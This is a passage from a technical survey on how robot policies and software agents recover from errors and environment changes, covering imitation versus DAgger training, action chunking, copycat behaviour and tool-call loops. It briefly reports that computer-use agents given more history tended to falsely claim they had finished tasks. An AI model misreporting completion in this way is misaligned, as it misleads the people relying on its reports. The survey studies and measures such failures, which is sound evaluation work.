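| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitating complete teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts alone, teacher scores each word | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student acts first, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The turn-by-turn mixture beat the best rival outside the DAgger family by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points for the two students, or about 18 and 17 extra fixes on the 466 runnable bugs. If the two methods' results were independent, each difference would have a standard error of nearly 3 points, so neither gain is secure alone, although the similar gains in both students strengthen the evidence. The reinforcement learning baseline is weak because it used only 293 tasks, so it provides little evidence of what a large developer can achieve with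 that method.

Some evidence suggests that the gains come from the mechanism Ross and colleagues described. Lauffer and colleagues measured how far the histories of student and expert drift apart, using ten bugs and many runs of each. The gap grew sharply between about turn 10 and turn 30 and kept growing afterwards, even though the student had trained on the expert's runs. Li and colleagues let their students act alone and compared their choices with the teacher's in the same situations. At the end of training, disagreement with the teacher was about 20% lower for students trained with the mixture than for those trained with plain imitation.

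But both studies counted bugs fixed from a normal start and did not measure recovery. A student that became a better programmer would also fix more bugs. To separate better recovery from better programming, a researcher would have to restart differently trained students from the same failed states and compare their gains there with their gains from a fresh start. The students are also much smaller than the models behind leading commercial agents, which have had far more training of other kinds.

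### Do agents already know about errors?

One can object that the robot argument applies only to systems that learn purely by imitating success, and that modern language models do not. Their training text is full of bug reports, failed builds and discussions of how to fix them. In reinforcement learning, the model then acts for itself and encounters its own mistakes, as DAgger was designed to ensure. Two results described earlier offer some support for this objection. In *Recovery-Bench*, GPT-5 did better relative to other models when it inherited a failed run than when it started fresh. In Gupta's GitLab test, the newer models completed every recoverable case with a recorded outcome.

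This objection is a good reason not to assume that a large commercial agent recovers as badly as an imitation-trained robot, but a weaker reason to expect it to recover well from every kind of fault. Reinforcement learning exposes an agent only to the errors that occur in its training environment. If the tools there never report a false success, an extra check never helps and always takes time, so training may teach the agent to skip it. The agent could then be excellent at reading error messages and still miss a suppressed write. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this happens in practice, because developers rarely describe the faults in their training environments.

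The robot results also suggest that it isn't enough to ask whether a system had broad prior training. *RoboRecover* (Li et al.) points out that π0.5 and UnifoLM both had it, yet their recovery rates were 64.4% and 48.0%. Fast-WAM, which had no earlier training on robot data, fell between them at 54.0%.

A second objection is that trainers may not need to run an agent into trouble to get recovery examples. They could take a recording of a successful run, insert a wrong step, write the reply the tool would have given and add a correction. This should work well for a mistyped file name, because the reply is predictable. It is less convincing for a wrong edit that breaks a distant part of a program, because the trainer would have to guess the test results, and in software it is usually easy to run the wrong step and see the actual results.

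The harder problem is that an inserted mistake lacks the reasoning that would have led an agent to make it. The small model in *RecordRoute* was far better at finding injected errors than natural ones. That gap is reason enough to check constructed examples against real failures before relying on them, even though finding an error in someone else's log is a different task from repairing one's own.

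The robot finding seems to carry over to small coding agents that learn mainly by imitation. Whether it applies to agents with extensive reinforcement learning is an open question for the evaluator.

### Building a test from the agent's own failures

To test recovery from natural failures, an evaluator first runs the agent on many tasks without interfering and saves snapshots of each run. For each failed run, the evaluator picks a snapshot taken after the first serious mistake and lets the agent continue from it several times. The evaluator should also run a set of continuations from just before the mistake. Comparing the two success rates shows how much harder the mistake made the task.

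The evaluator should decide in advance how to choose the snapshot. The *RoboRecover* annotators looked for the point from which the agent never recovered, but this selects the cases in which recovery had already failed. Choosing the first step that made the task longer or harder avoids some of that bias. The evaluator should also keep the runs in which the agent erred and then repaired the error unaided, because a set of failed runs alone leaves out every successful recovery.

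Evaluators also choose how much of the past to restore. In *RoboRecover*, each policy starts in the messy scene with an empty history, so it has no memory of having caused the mess. A software agent that keeps its message history also keeps its mistaken reasoning and may go on copying its earlier actions. An agent given only the files starts without either. Running both versions shows whether the damage is mainly in the environment or in the history.

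Testing an agent on its own failures gives a good idea of what its users will experience, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison between agents. A strong agent fails mostly on hard tasks, so it may recover from fewer of its failures than a weak agent that fails on easy ones. Evaluators can instead pool failures from several agents, test every agent on the same cases, and report results separately for each agent that produced the failures. If they filter cases by difficulty, they should measure difficulty with agents that aren't being compared.

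Injected faults are still necessary because they allow matched runs and can include dangerous faults that might take thousands of ordinary runs to appear. Natural failures contain the false beliefs and half-finished work that agents actually produce. Evaluations should report the two scores separately, because an average depends on the proportion of injected and natural failures. In *RoboRecover*, for example, action-perturbed cases make up 127 of the 200 LIBERO tests, so π0.5 ranks first largely because of its results on those cases.

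Finally, the test has to differ from the training. Both robot benchmarks held out individual cases, which shows only that a system can handle new examples of the kinds of fault it trained on. A stricter test holds out whole kinds of fault. Suppose an agent has trained on hundreds of timeouts where the right response was to repeat the call. It will do well on new timeouts of the same sort. The evaluator can then add a timeout in which the call booked a flight but the reply was lost, so repeating the call would book a second flight. An agent that has learned to recover, and not just to retry, will check for a booking before it repeats the call.

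Evaluators of commercial agents usually can't find out which faults appeared in training. They can still write new faults, keep them private and replace them after use. They can also vary a familiar fault so that the usual remedy no longer works. If an agent scores well on the standard version but much worse on the variants, it probably memorized its response to the standard version.

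## The cost of acting for long without looking

An agent can't begin to recover from a change until it observes it. Many robot policies carry out several actions between camera images, and software agents can do the same with clicks and tool calls. The robot experiments only partly support the expectation that looking more often helps a system cope with a change.

### Chunks, query intervals and stale actions

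An *action chunk* is a sequence of actions that a policy predicts at once. The policy predicts H actions and executes the first Q before it observes again. Q is called the *query interval* and can't exceed H. With H = 10 and Q = 5, the policy plans ten small movements from one image, makes the first five, discards the rest and takes a new image.

An action is *stale* if the policy chose it from an observation made before a change. When something moves just after an observation, the robot carries out up to Q stale actions before it can respond. If the change comes at a random moment, the robot carries out about Q/2 stale actions on average. Stale actions aren't always wrong. In CALVIN-MAX, X-VLA did better after some visual changes if it kept the queue it had planned from the clean view.

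Stale actions matter most when the target keeps moving. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm pick cubes off a conveyor belt. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns images and an instruction into movements. At 20 actions per second, a chunk of 15 actions takes 0.75 seconds. The faster belt carries a cube 3.75 cm in that time, so a grasp aimed at the cube's old position would miss.

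*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why robot researchers use chunks anyway. A chunk keeps the arm moving while the model computes its next prediction. It also reduces the jerks between predictions that don't join smoothly. The most common argument for chunks is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, express the trade-off as a simple model. Suppose a run has L actions, each switch to a new chunk costs c, and drifting off course within a chunk costs kQ ln Q, which grows faster than the chunk's length. The run contains L/Q chunks, so:

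total cost = (L/Q)(c + kQ ln Q) = L(c/Q + k ln Q)

The first term falls as Q grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where −c/Q² + k/Q = 0, which gives Q = c/k. If the switching overhead c is eight times k, the best interval is eight actions. If a less predictable world doubles k, the best interval falls to four.

Wang and colleagues assume the form of the drift cost and use the model only to show that a best interval can exist. When they varied Q for π0.5 in simulation, success did rise and then fall. They also found that all the actions in a chunk rely on the same parts of the image to nearly the same degree, so the later actions depend on information that is going out of date.

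### Fourteen policies and a changed scene

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, directly tested whether looking more often helps after a change. Their benchmark has 8,000 pairs of simulated runs, 1,000 for each of eight changes: the target moves, its destination moves, the camera shifts, the lighting changes, the surface theme changes, sensor noise begins, distracting objects appear, or an obstacle blocks the approach. Both runs in a pair share every action until the gripper first comes near the relevant object. The scene then changes in one of them and stays changed.

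All fourteen policies did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. They failed in 20.8% to 56.1% of the cases they had completed undisturbed. Eleven of them did worst when the target was moved.

The team then varied Q for four policies on a fixed set of 800 pairs. Each cell shows the percentage of successful runs without the change, followed by the percentage with it.

| Policy | Q = 2 | Q = 4 | Q = 8 | Q = 12 | Q = 16 |
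|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 21.9 → 10.8 | 40.0 → 19.0 | 52.4 → 29.5 | 57.6 → 34.6 | 60.4 → 39.2 |
| π0.5 | 74.1 → 61.1 | 77.2 → 64.1 | 80.0 → 67.2 | not possible | not possible |
| GR00T N1.7 | 61.2 → 41.9 | 66.2 → 48.2 | 69.2 → 51.4 | 65.5 → 53.2 | 66.1 → 50.8 |
| Fast-WAM | 38.2 → 18.2 | 47.4 → 25.0 | 47.6 → 28.0 | 46.8 → 26.4 | 43.9 → 25.9 |

The loss stayed between 11.1 and 23.0 points in all 18 settings, though it should shrink towards zero as Q falls if stale actions caused most of the damage. π0.5 lost about 13 points at every interval. After a change, none of the four policies had its best success rate at the shortest interval.

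X-VLA's results also show that the loss can be misleading on its own. Success after the change rose from 10.8% at Q = 2 to 39.2% at Q = 16, but the loss also grew, from 11.1 to 21.1 points. An evaluator who chose the setting with the smallest loss would choose Q = 2, which fails in nearly nine out of ten runs after the change.

The loss was smaller at Q = 2 because X-VLA succeeded in only 21.9% of undisturbed runs and so couldn't lose more than 21.9 points. Its success rate after the change was 49% of its undisturbed rate at Q = 2 and 65% at Q = 16, so it lost a larger share of its successes at Q = 2. The same problem affects comparisons between policies. SmolVLA lost the fewest points of the fourteen policies, but it had completed only 26.1% of cases undisturbed, and it failed 56.1% of those after the change, the largest share of any policy.

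The sweep is weaker evidence against frequent looking than it appears from the table. For X-VLA and GR00T, Zhang and colleagues set H equal to Q, so a policy that looked again every two actions also predicted only two at a time. X-VLA normally predicts and executes 30, and its poor results at Q = 2 may come from the unfamiliar setting. For π0.5 and Fast-WAM, H stayed the same throughout, and success after a change varied less, by about 6 points for π0.5 and 10 for Fast-WAM.

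Looking sooner may also leave part of the loss in place. In a separate test of 1,000 camera shifts, X-VLA succeeded in 68.2% of runs with the original view, 12.4% when the camera moved partway through, and 1.3% when it moved before the start. A policy that can barely work from the new view gains little from seeing it a few actions earlier. To measure how much of the loss comes from timing at each interval, the sweep would need runs with the change in place from the start.

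Some failures involved no stale actions. In the camera test of three policies, there were 84 cases where a policy succeeded with the original view and with the camera moved from the start, but failed when the camera moved midway. In 13 of those cases, the policy looked again before acting. Better use of each image can also help. When the researchers cleaned up noisy images before X-VLA processed them, its success after the noise began rose from 40.7% to 47.7% with no change to the query interval.

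### Why looking more often can hurt a robot

All four policies in the sweep did worse at Q = 2 than at Q = 8 even when nothing changed. Zeng and colleagues attribute this kind of result to short memory. Most imitation-trained policies receive only the latest one or two camera frames, while the people who demonstrate the task remember what they have just done.

Suppose a demonstrator holds a table leg above its hole for a moment before inserting it. The policy learns that this scene is sometimes followed by more waiting and sometimes by insertion, but the two frames it sees don't show how long it has already waited. If it decides again after every action, it may keep waiting until time runs out. Committing to 15 actions at once can carry it through the rest of the pause and the insertion.

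To test this explanation, the team replaced the human demonstrators with programs that chose each action using only what the policy could observe. Success then peaked at or near Q = 1 in all four simulated tasks and generally fell as Q grew, whereas with human demonstrations it had peaked at an intermediate Q. In the table-leg task, adding hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements to the program restored the intermediate peak. Policies that looked often also failed as expected, repeating a sensible approach without grasping or inserting the leg.

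Policies with more memory also did best with shorter intervals. With 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, the best interval was six actions for a policy that received two frames and one or two actions for policies that received 16 or 20. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden pauses, the best long-memory policies looked at least every three actions and reached 93.2%, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy.

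The pattern also appeared on real robots. When the task was to tip a single pill out of a bottle, the two-frame policy succeeded in 50% of trials at Q = 2 and 75% at Q = 8. The eight-frame policy succeeded in 90% at Q = 2 and 60% at Q = 8. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the difference between 90% and 75% could be chance. The reversal is more convincing because it also occurred in a second task, sliding a paper slip into a tight bag. Twelve frames did no better than eight on either task at Q = 2, perhaps because longer histories require more training data.

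The main competing explanation is that chunks help by limiting compounding errors. Zeng and colleagues discuss earlier work by Zhang, Pfrommer and others, which found that long intervals can help even when the demonstrator has no hidden memory. Zeng's team saw the same effect with 100 demonstrations, where the best interval was four actions, but the effect nearly disappeared with 200 or more. Three rounds of expert corrections, collected with a variant of DAgger, barely changed the best interval.

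These results suggest that compounding errors matter most when data is scarce and that short memory matters more once there are a few hundred demonstrations. But the team compared the two explanations directly on only one task. They also didn't deliberately change any scene mid-run, so their results don't show that long-memory policies recover better from outside changes.

Even two versions of the same model can need different intervals. On the conveyor belt, Li and colleagues found that π0.5 did best at Q = 5 after 1,000 steps of extra training and at Q = 15 after 5,000. The version with more training barely moved during the first few actions of each chunk. When it received a new observation after five actions, the scene had hardly changed, and it predicted the same slow start. Its successful runs at Q = 5 took 15.1 seconds and 61 model calls, compared with 8.6 seconds and about 12 calls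 at Q = 15.

The time taken to compute a prediction also matters. At Q = 10, policies that stopped the robot while they computed the next chunk succeeded in 20% of trials, while methods that computed it as the robot moved reached 60% to 75%. On the fast belt, raising the action rate from 20 to 30 per second increased one method's success from 13% to 93%, because the cube moved less while the robot completed the same number of actions. Most of these comparisons used 15 to 20 trials per setting, so small differences mean little. Evaluators should record the age of each observation in seconds as well as in actions.

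Short intervals are most useful when the robot's movements are unreliable. Zhao, Bogdanovic and colleagues (*Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies*, 2026) found that in a peg-insertion task, six actions per chunk worked best when movements were accurate, but two worked better than six when the researchers added a lot of random noise. They then trained a small controller to choose the interval based on the current situation. It used long chunks while the arm moved through open space and short ones during insertion, and it outperformed the fixed interval of six.

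The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to when to look. Li and colleagues made π0.5 look sooner whenever its predictions were uncertain, but this never beat the best fixed interval between looks. Computing the uncertainty added delay, and a policy can be confident about an object's position just before the object moves. Uncertainty is probably a poor guide for software agents too, because an agent's confidence in an address it read ten minutes ago is no evidence that the address is still current.

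### From action chunks to action batches

The software counterpart of a chunk is an *action batch*, a group of tool calls, clicks or script lines that an agent executes between two observations. An agent may request several tool calls in parallel, so that none can use another's result. It may also send several clicks after one screenshot, or write a long script and see only the final output.

Following a fixed plan is slightly different from acting without looking, because the agent may observe after every action and still follow an old decision. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) separates observing from planning with prompts that tell an agent to plan at regular intervals but act one step at a time. An evaluator should record both how often the agent observes and how often it reconsiders its plan.

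*CUA-Gym* (2026) trains agents to operate a computer and lets them put several mouse and keyboard actions into one response. The computer carries these out in order with no screenshot between them. Agents began batching actions this way during reinforcement learning, although they were not instructed to and the format did not require it.

Efficiency scores encourage the same habit. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) compares agents with efficient human routes through the same tasks. The agent UI-TARS-1.5 completed 40.3% of tasks, but its efficiency score was 14.4% when human actions were counted singly and 9.1% when they were counted in groups. A developer who trains an agent to raise the grouped score will teach it to look less often. That is harmless in a benchmark where nothing changes, but elsewhere it could make the agent slower to notice changes.

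### What software experiments have measured

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary a software agent's batch size or replanning frequency while an evaluator changes the environment mid-task. The available measurements come from ordinary tasks or from settings where other participants act independently.

*PilotRL* (2025) tested an agent using an 8-billion-parameter model in BabyAI, a simple simulated world. Success fell by 14.96% when the agent updated its plan every five steps instead of every step. The average run lasted 18.2 steps with updates every two steps and 24.5 with updates every five. But the agent was trained with plan updates at every step, so the longer intervals were unfamiliar to it. X-VLA may have had the opposite problem when the sweep forced it to look more often than usual.

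A plan can be wrong from the start even if the environment never changes. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents that revised their plans once after exploring a website completed substantially more tasks. The revised plans were less like human plans than the originals, but easier to carry out. This experiment supports looking before committing to a plan, but provides little evidence about how often to look afterwards.

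*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) comes closest to testing an agent in a changing world, since its agent cooperates with a partner that acts independently. The agent replanned when the partner's behaviour contradicted its expectations. In one setting, it replanned an average of 2.0 times per episode and earned a reward of 1,533. An agent that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times and earned 1,490, while one that asked another language model when to replan did so 119 times and earned 1,480.

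Well-timed replanning can therefore match much more frequent replanning. But the agent could see its partner's behaviour without checking for it, so this method can't replace deliberate checks for silent changes.

Looking also takes time in software. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that replanning becomes slower and less predictable as an agent accumulates messages, observations and records of failures. On a long task, each extra look may take longer than the last.

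An agent can look too soon after acting. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a faster connection between agents and the computers they control, which cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from two or three seconds to between 2 and 28 milliseconds. In one run, GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" window, but the first screenshot was taken before the window appeared. The next screenshot, 5.8 seconds later, showed it. An agent that trusted the first image might think its click had failed and click again. Evaluators should therefore give the interface time to update before they count a screenshot as fresh evidence.

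### How software changes the trade-off

Software agents have less need to batch actions to make up for a short memory. *CANDID* (2026) describes computer-use agents that already keep a history of earlier screenshots and responses, so they can usually tell how long they have been waiting and which of two plans they chose. If robots benefit from batching mainly because their memory is short, checking the screen after every action should lower these agents' success rate less than it would for robots, although it would still slow them down.

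More history doesn't guarantee better results, though. *CANDID* found that giving agents more history or more steps reduced some failures from running out of steps, but the agents then tended to falsely claim they had finished rather than succeed.

Many software environments also don't change between calls. If only the agent is editing a folder, it can make ten edits in a row without risk of an outside change. The danger is that one of its own actions fails and the rest of the batch continues. Suppose the first line of a script should switch to a temporary folder and the second deletes everything in the current folder. If the first line fails and the script continues, the second deletes the wrong files. A good test should include both failed actions and outside changes, because an agent could handle one well and the other badly.

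A script can also contain its own checks, unlike a fixed sequence of robot movements. In the clinic task, a script could read the location again just before booking and stop if it had changed. Some databases offer stronger protection by accepting a write only if the record still has the version number that the agent read earlier.

With such checks, a long batch can be safer than a series of single actions. An agent that reads a page, thinks for ten seconds and then books relies on information that is ten seconds old. A script that reads and books within a few milliseconds leaves much less time for anything to change, even if the model sees nothing until the script ends. The evaluator should therefore record how old the information behind each write is, as well as how often the model observes. However, a script that checks only the location won't notice that the clinic has cancelled the session.

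The number of stale actions is also a poorer measure of harm in software than in robotics. A robot that makes seven stale movements may still correct its course from the next image, but a single irreversible write can do more damage than twenty stale searches.

### Testing the effect of batch size

A designer can adapt the robot sweep to software as follows:

1. Choose several limits on the number of actions between observations, such as 1, 4 and 16. Test the agent at each limit with no change. If success collapses at one of them, the agent may simply be unused to working that way.
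2. Save a snapshot just after the agent has observed the value that will change, and restore it for every limit. All the runs then share the same history. In LIBERO-MAX, changing the query interval could also change what the robot did before the scene changed.
3. From each restored snapshot, run the task once without the change and once with the change made before the agent's next action. Add a Pre run, with the new value in place before the observation.
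4. Make the change visible in the next observation. Otherwise, a smaller batch may provide no new evidence.
5. Record every action between the change and the first observation that shows it. Separate reads, reversible writes and irreversible writes, and note which actions were still correct after the change.

Imposing limits on batch length is better than comparing the long and short batches an agent chooses for itself. Agents may use long batches for easy, familiar work and short ones when they are struggling, so a simple comparison could make long batches look safer than they are.

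The designer should also decide whether scripts may contain their own checks, and test both versions if possible. Forbidding checks isolates the effect of acting without looking, while allowing them gives a better idea of how the agent would perform in use.

A further run can test whether stale actions caused the failures. The software stops the batch as soon as the change occurs and shows the agent the new state. If the agent then succeeds as often as it does when the new value is in place from the start, stale actions probably caused the failures. If it still fails, it may be unable to revise its plan, and a shorter batch is unlikely to help much.

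For each limit, the report should give success with and without the change, and the difference between them. The X-VLA results show why all three are necessary, since the smallest drop in success occurred at the setting with the lowest success. Irreversible stale writes should have their own column, because two settings with the same success rate may differ greatly in the harm they cause.

Placing the change immediately after an observation tests the worst case, which is useful for finding weaknesses but exaggerates the risk in ordinary use. Suppose an agent must issue ten invoices using an exchange rate. Looking and deciding takes 3 seconds each time, and issuing an invoice takes 0.2 seconds. If the rate changes just after the first look, an agent that looks before every invoice issues one with the old rate, while an agent that looks only once issues all ten with it.

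In normal use, the rate might have a 0.1% chance of changing in any second. The agent that looks every time issues each invoice 3.2 seconds after its latest look, so it can expect about 10 × 0.0032 = 0.032 invoices with an old rate. The agent that looks once issues its invoices between 3.2 and 5 seconds after looking, so it can expect about 0.041. The worst-case test shows a tenfold difference, but in normal use the agent that looks once can expect less than a third more invoices with an old rate, because the agent that looks every time takes 32 seconds instead of 5, which leaves more time for the rate to change. Evaluators should therefore also run cases in which the change comes at a random time, as often as it would in the intended use.

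## Whether the agent is copying its own earlier actions

Looking more often doesn't help if the agent's next action depends mainly on its last one. Researchers who train robots and driving systems by imitation call it the *copycat problem* when a policy learns to repeat its previous action instead of responding to the scene. Language-model agents also repeat themselves, though not always for the same reason.

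### A high score for doing the same thing again

Suppose a recording of a person driving contains 1,000 steps, and on 950 of them the driver does the same thing as on the step before. A policy that only repeats the previous action predicts 95% of the steps correctly, but it misses all 50 changes, such as when a light turns green or a pedestrian steps out. A second policy bases its actions on the scene and is wrong on 6% of steps, both when the driver's action changes and when it stays the same. It gets 47 of the 50 changes right, but its overall accuracy is only 94%, so a developer who chooses by accuracy on recorded data will choose the first policy.

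The copier does even worse when it drives, because it has only its own earlier actions to copy. If it starts with the brake on, it never moves. On recorded data, it is wrong for only one step each time the driver switches from brake to accelerator, because it then copies the driver's new action. A perturbation also calls for a change of action, so a recovery test can expose a copier that looks excellent on recorded data.

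*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that extra information can make a policy worse in this way. In one example, a driver brakes for a pedestrian, and braking turns on a dashboard light. A policy trained with the dashboard visible can predict braking from the light, so on the road it brakes only when the light is already on. With the dashboard hidden, the policy has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

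Their experiments used a simple car simulation, a hopping robot and three Atari games. They trained pairs of policies on the same demonstrations. The policies in each pair were identical except that one could also see the previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. The policies that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted unseen demonstrations more accurately but scored lower when it played.

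The researchers added that clue deliberately, but the same thing can happen with ordinary history. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game GTA V, where one policy also received the car's recent path. It predicted recorded driving better than the policy without the path, but averaged 6.49 collisions instead of 3.38 and needed 2.94 interventions instead of 1.30. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the pattern across the measures is more convincing than any single measure.

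Their remedy is to test which inputs matter. They train one policy that can work with any subset of its inputs, run it with different subsets, and keep the subset that earns the most reward. In the car simulation and the hopping task, this recovered most of the lost performance within tens of runs. The method works best when the inputs separate into distinct factors, which raw camera images don't.

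### What the policy needs from its history

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the "copycat problem" in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect the problem when the demonstrator's actions change little from one step to the next and the policy can work out the previous action from its recent observations. They tested this on six simulated bodies, such as a walker and a robot arm, and hid all speeds from the policies. A policy then needs two frames to judge how fast it is moving, but those frames also reveal what it just did.

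To measure copying, the team trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. A lower prediction error means that a policy's actions depend more on its past actions. The error was lower for the imitating policy than for the demonstrator in all six tasks, by a factor of about 3 for one robot body and almost 40 for another. One walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Some policies imitating a running robot never started to move.

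The remedy was to train the policy against a second network, which learns to reconstruct the previous action from the policy's internal features. The policy learns features that make this reconstruction fail. The second network also receives the correct next action as input, so training doesn't push the policy to discard information that the two actions share. With an added limit on how much information the features carry, the walker's average reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the demonstrator.

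In the hopping task, training against the opponent alone made the policy's error on recorded data about ten times larger but more than doubled its reward. An evaluator therefore can't use prediction accuracy on recordings to detect copying or to confirm that it has been fixed.

Removing the history altogether is usually the wrong fix, because the same history that can lead a policy to copy its earlier actions can also help it identify its situation. Even the ordinary two-frame policy had a higher average reward than a one-frame policy in five of the six tasks. This fits the finding that robots with longer memories can look more often without getting stuck in a pause.

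In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) built a driving test that keeps the past fixed and changes what the car should do next. They took 3,888 recorded scenes, each starting with one second of driving, and added other plausible destinations that required a turn or a lane change, producing about 9,100 cases. The planner then drove in a simulator where its own movements affected what it saw next.

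An imitation-trained planner reached 51.0% of the original destinations but only 20.6% of those in the expanded set. That drop overstates the copying, because the planner receives the map and recent traffic movements but not the destination, so nothing in its input indicated that it should turn. Choosing whichever of its six proposed paths ended nearest the goal raised the second figure to 30.8%. The remaining gap suggests that it often proposed no good path except the usual continuation, though the new routes may also be harder.

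Adding reinforcement learning, with the destination as an input, raised completion on the expanded set to 49.6%. But collisions also rose from 15.6% to 22.3%, and road departures from 8.9% to 26.8%. The imitation-only planner had got stuck in 44.7% of cases. A planner that stops copying isn't necessarily safe, so a recovery score needs to count the damage done on the way.

### Earlier mistakes that make new ones more likely

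Each time a language model acts, its input includes its own earlier replies. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether mistakes in those replies cause more mistakes. Their task needs almost no skill. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. At every turn, it gets a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total.

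Most of the models made almost no errors on the first turn. But even the best one in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce roughly that result, since 0.955¹⁵ is about 0.5, but accuracy fell as the runs went on. The cause could be the length of the input or the model's own earlier errors in it.

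To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format, chose what fraction of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Every version of the conversation was the same length. They counted an answer as correct if it updated the previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong.

Both explanations were right for the smaller models. Their accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a flawless history, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean. Errors in the history still lowered their accuracy, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*.

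By contrast, the Qwen3 reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 with reasoning switched on, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not have the same effect. One possible cause is that reinforcement learning had taught the Qwen3 models to look for a correct answer instead of the most likely continuation. Another is that the software deleted their reasoning from previous turns, so they began reasoning afresh each turn. Their written reasoning did not refer to earlier answers.

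This is good news for current agents, most of which reason before they act, but the task made earlier answers easy to ignore. All the words and numbers were still in the conversation, so a model could recompute the total without relying on those answers. An agent that wrongly believes it has saved a file has to open the folder to correct that belief, because more reasoning won't reveal the mistake. The models are from 2025, and Sinha and colleagues tested this immunity only in the Qwen3 family.

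Other remedies worked less well. Prompting models to check their previous total helped one family of models at first, but the checks used up the context and accuracy later collapsed. Keeping only the most recent turns in context helped Gemma3-12B a good deal. That works for a running total because the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns, but an agent repairing software may need something it read 50 turns earlier.

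Sinha and colleagues also read failed agent runs that another team had annotated, looking for cases where the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that self-conditioning resembled the pattern in roughly 20% of failed runs on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and web searches, 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulator of household tasks, and 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. This is weak evidence that self-conditioning caused the failures, because nobody reran the agents with the mistakes removed, and one category the team searched, plans that were too long or illogical, could have other causes.

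The running total doesn't test whether an agent repeats an action, since each turn requires a new number. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) comes closer to the robot problem. It reports that agents imitate their own earlier replies as if these were worked examples, and that they do so more strongly when the context is longer, even if the environment is in the same state. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) describes a similar pattern in conversation, where a model's final answer closely follows its previous reply even though new instructions have made that reply wrong.

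### Repeated calls that return nothing new

Repeated tool calls are easy to count, but deciding which ones are mistakes is harder. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a repeated call as a loop only if it has the same arguments and gets the same reply as before. In the paper's example, an agent has to find online servers in a grid and mark each one as visited. It runs the same search three times without marking the server it found, so it gets the same coordinates each time.

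Loops were common in CodeGym, a collection of tasks that take many tool calls. The small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it kept its full history, and in 57.3% when the software summarized older steps to save space. Runs with loops also failed more often. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% of looping runs failed, compared with 12% of the others. Hard tasks could cause both the looping and the failure, so this comparison doesn't show how much harm the loops do.

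The team's most useful experiment for diagnosing copying removed the record of the agent's latest completed call. They rebuilt 300 histories and made two versions of each, one with that call and its reply and one without. They then sampled the agent's next action eight times from each version. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and 48.8% when it was missing.

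A copycat agent would do the opposite, because it needs to see its previous action to copy it. Here the agent mostly repeated itself because it no longer had a record of what it had done. Lost records don't explain every repeat, though. In about a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call even though the exact text of that call was still in its context. When software blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result, the agent still proposed a repeat in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block.

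Chen and colleagues then trained the agent to avoid loops, using examples from its own runs. For each loop, they looked later in the same run for the first action that was different and didn't loop. Training made that action more likely and the looping action less likely, given the history just before the loop. The method needs no correct answers or human labels, and even failed runs can supply examples.

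With 8,000 such pairs, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that contained a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than five. But its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Most of the looping runs would apparently have failed anyway, and the loops mainly wasted time, so a low loop rate is a poor substitute for a recovery score. Larger models gained more. Qwen3-32B looped in 12.9% of runs instead of 38.5%, and its success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

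The exact rule can also count a careful check as a loop in a test of hidden changes. Suppose an agent reads the clinic's address, then rereads the page after some other work, before booking. The second read counts as a loop if the address is the same, but not if it has changed, because the page then returns something new. Rerunning a program's tests after an attempted fix also counts as a loop if the same test fails with the same message, even though the agent has learned that its fix didn't work. So does retrying after a timeout if the second attempt also times out.

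Training against loops could therefore discourage agents from rechecking records that usually stay the same. The published results are partly reassuring, because the share of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls that returned new information rose from 29.9% to 69.8%. But Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the trained agent still checked when checking was worthwhile. When scoring repeats, an evaluator can avoid most false alarms by excluding those that follow a change to the environment, a possibly temporary error, or a wait long enough for the record to have changed.

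### Taking over someone else's unfinished work

Another way to study the influence of history is to give an agent a half-finished task and vary what it learns about the earlier work. *Recovery-Bench* does this with failed runs. The figures below come from its developer, Letta, which builds memory systems for agents and so has a commercial interest in the result.

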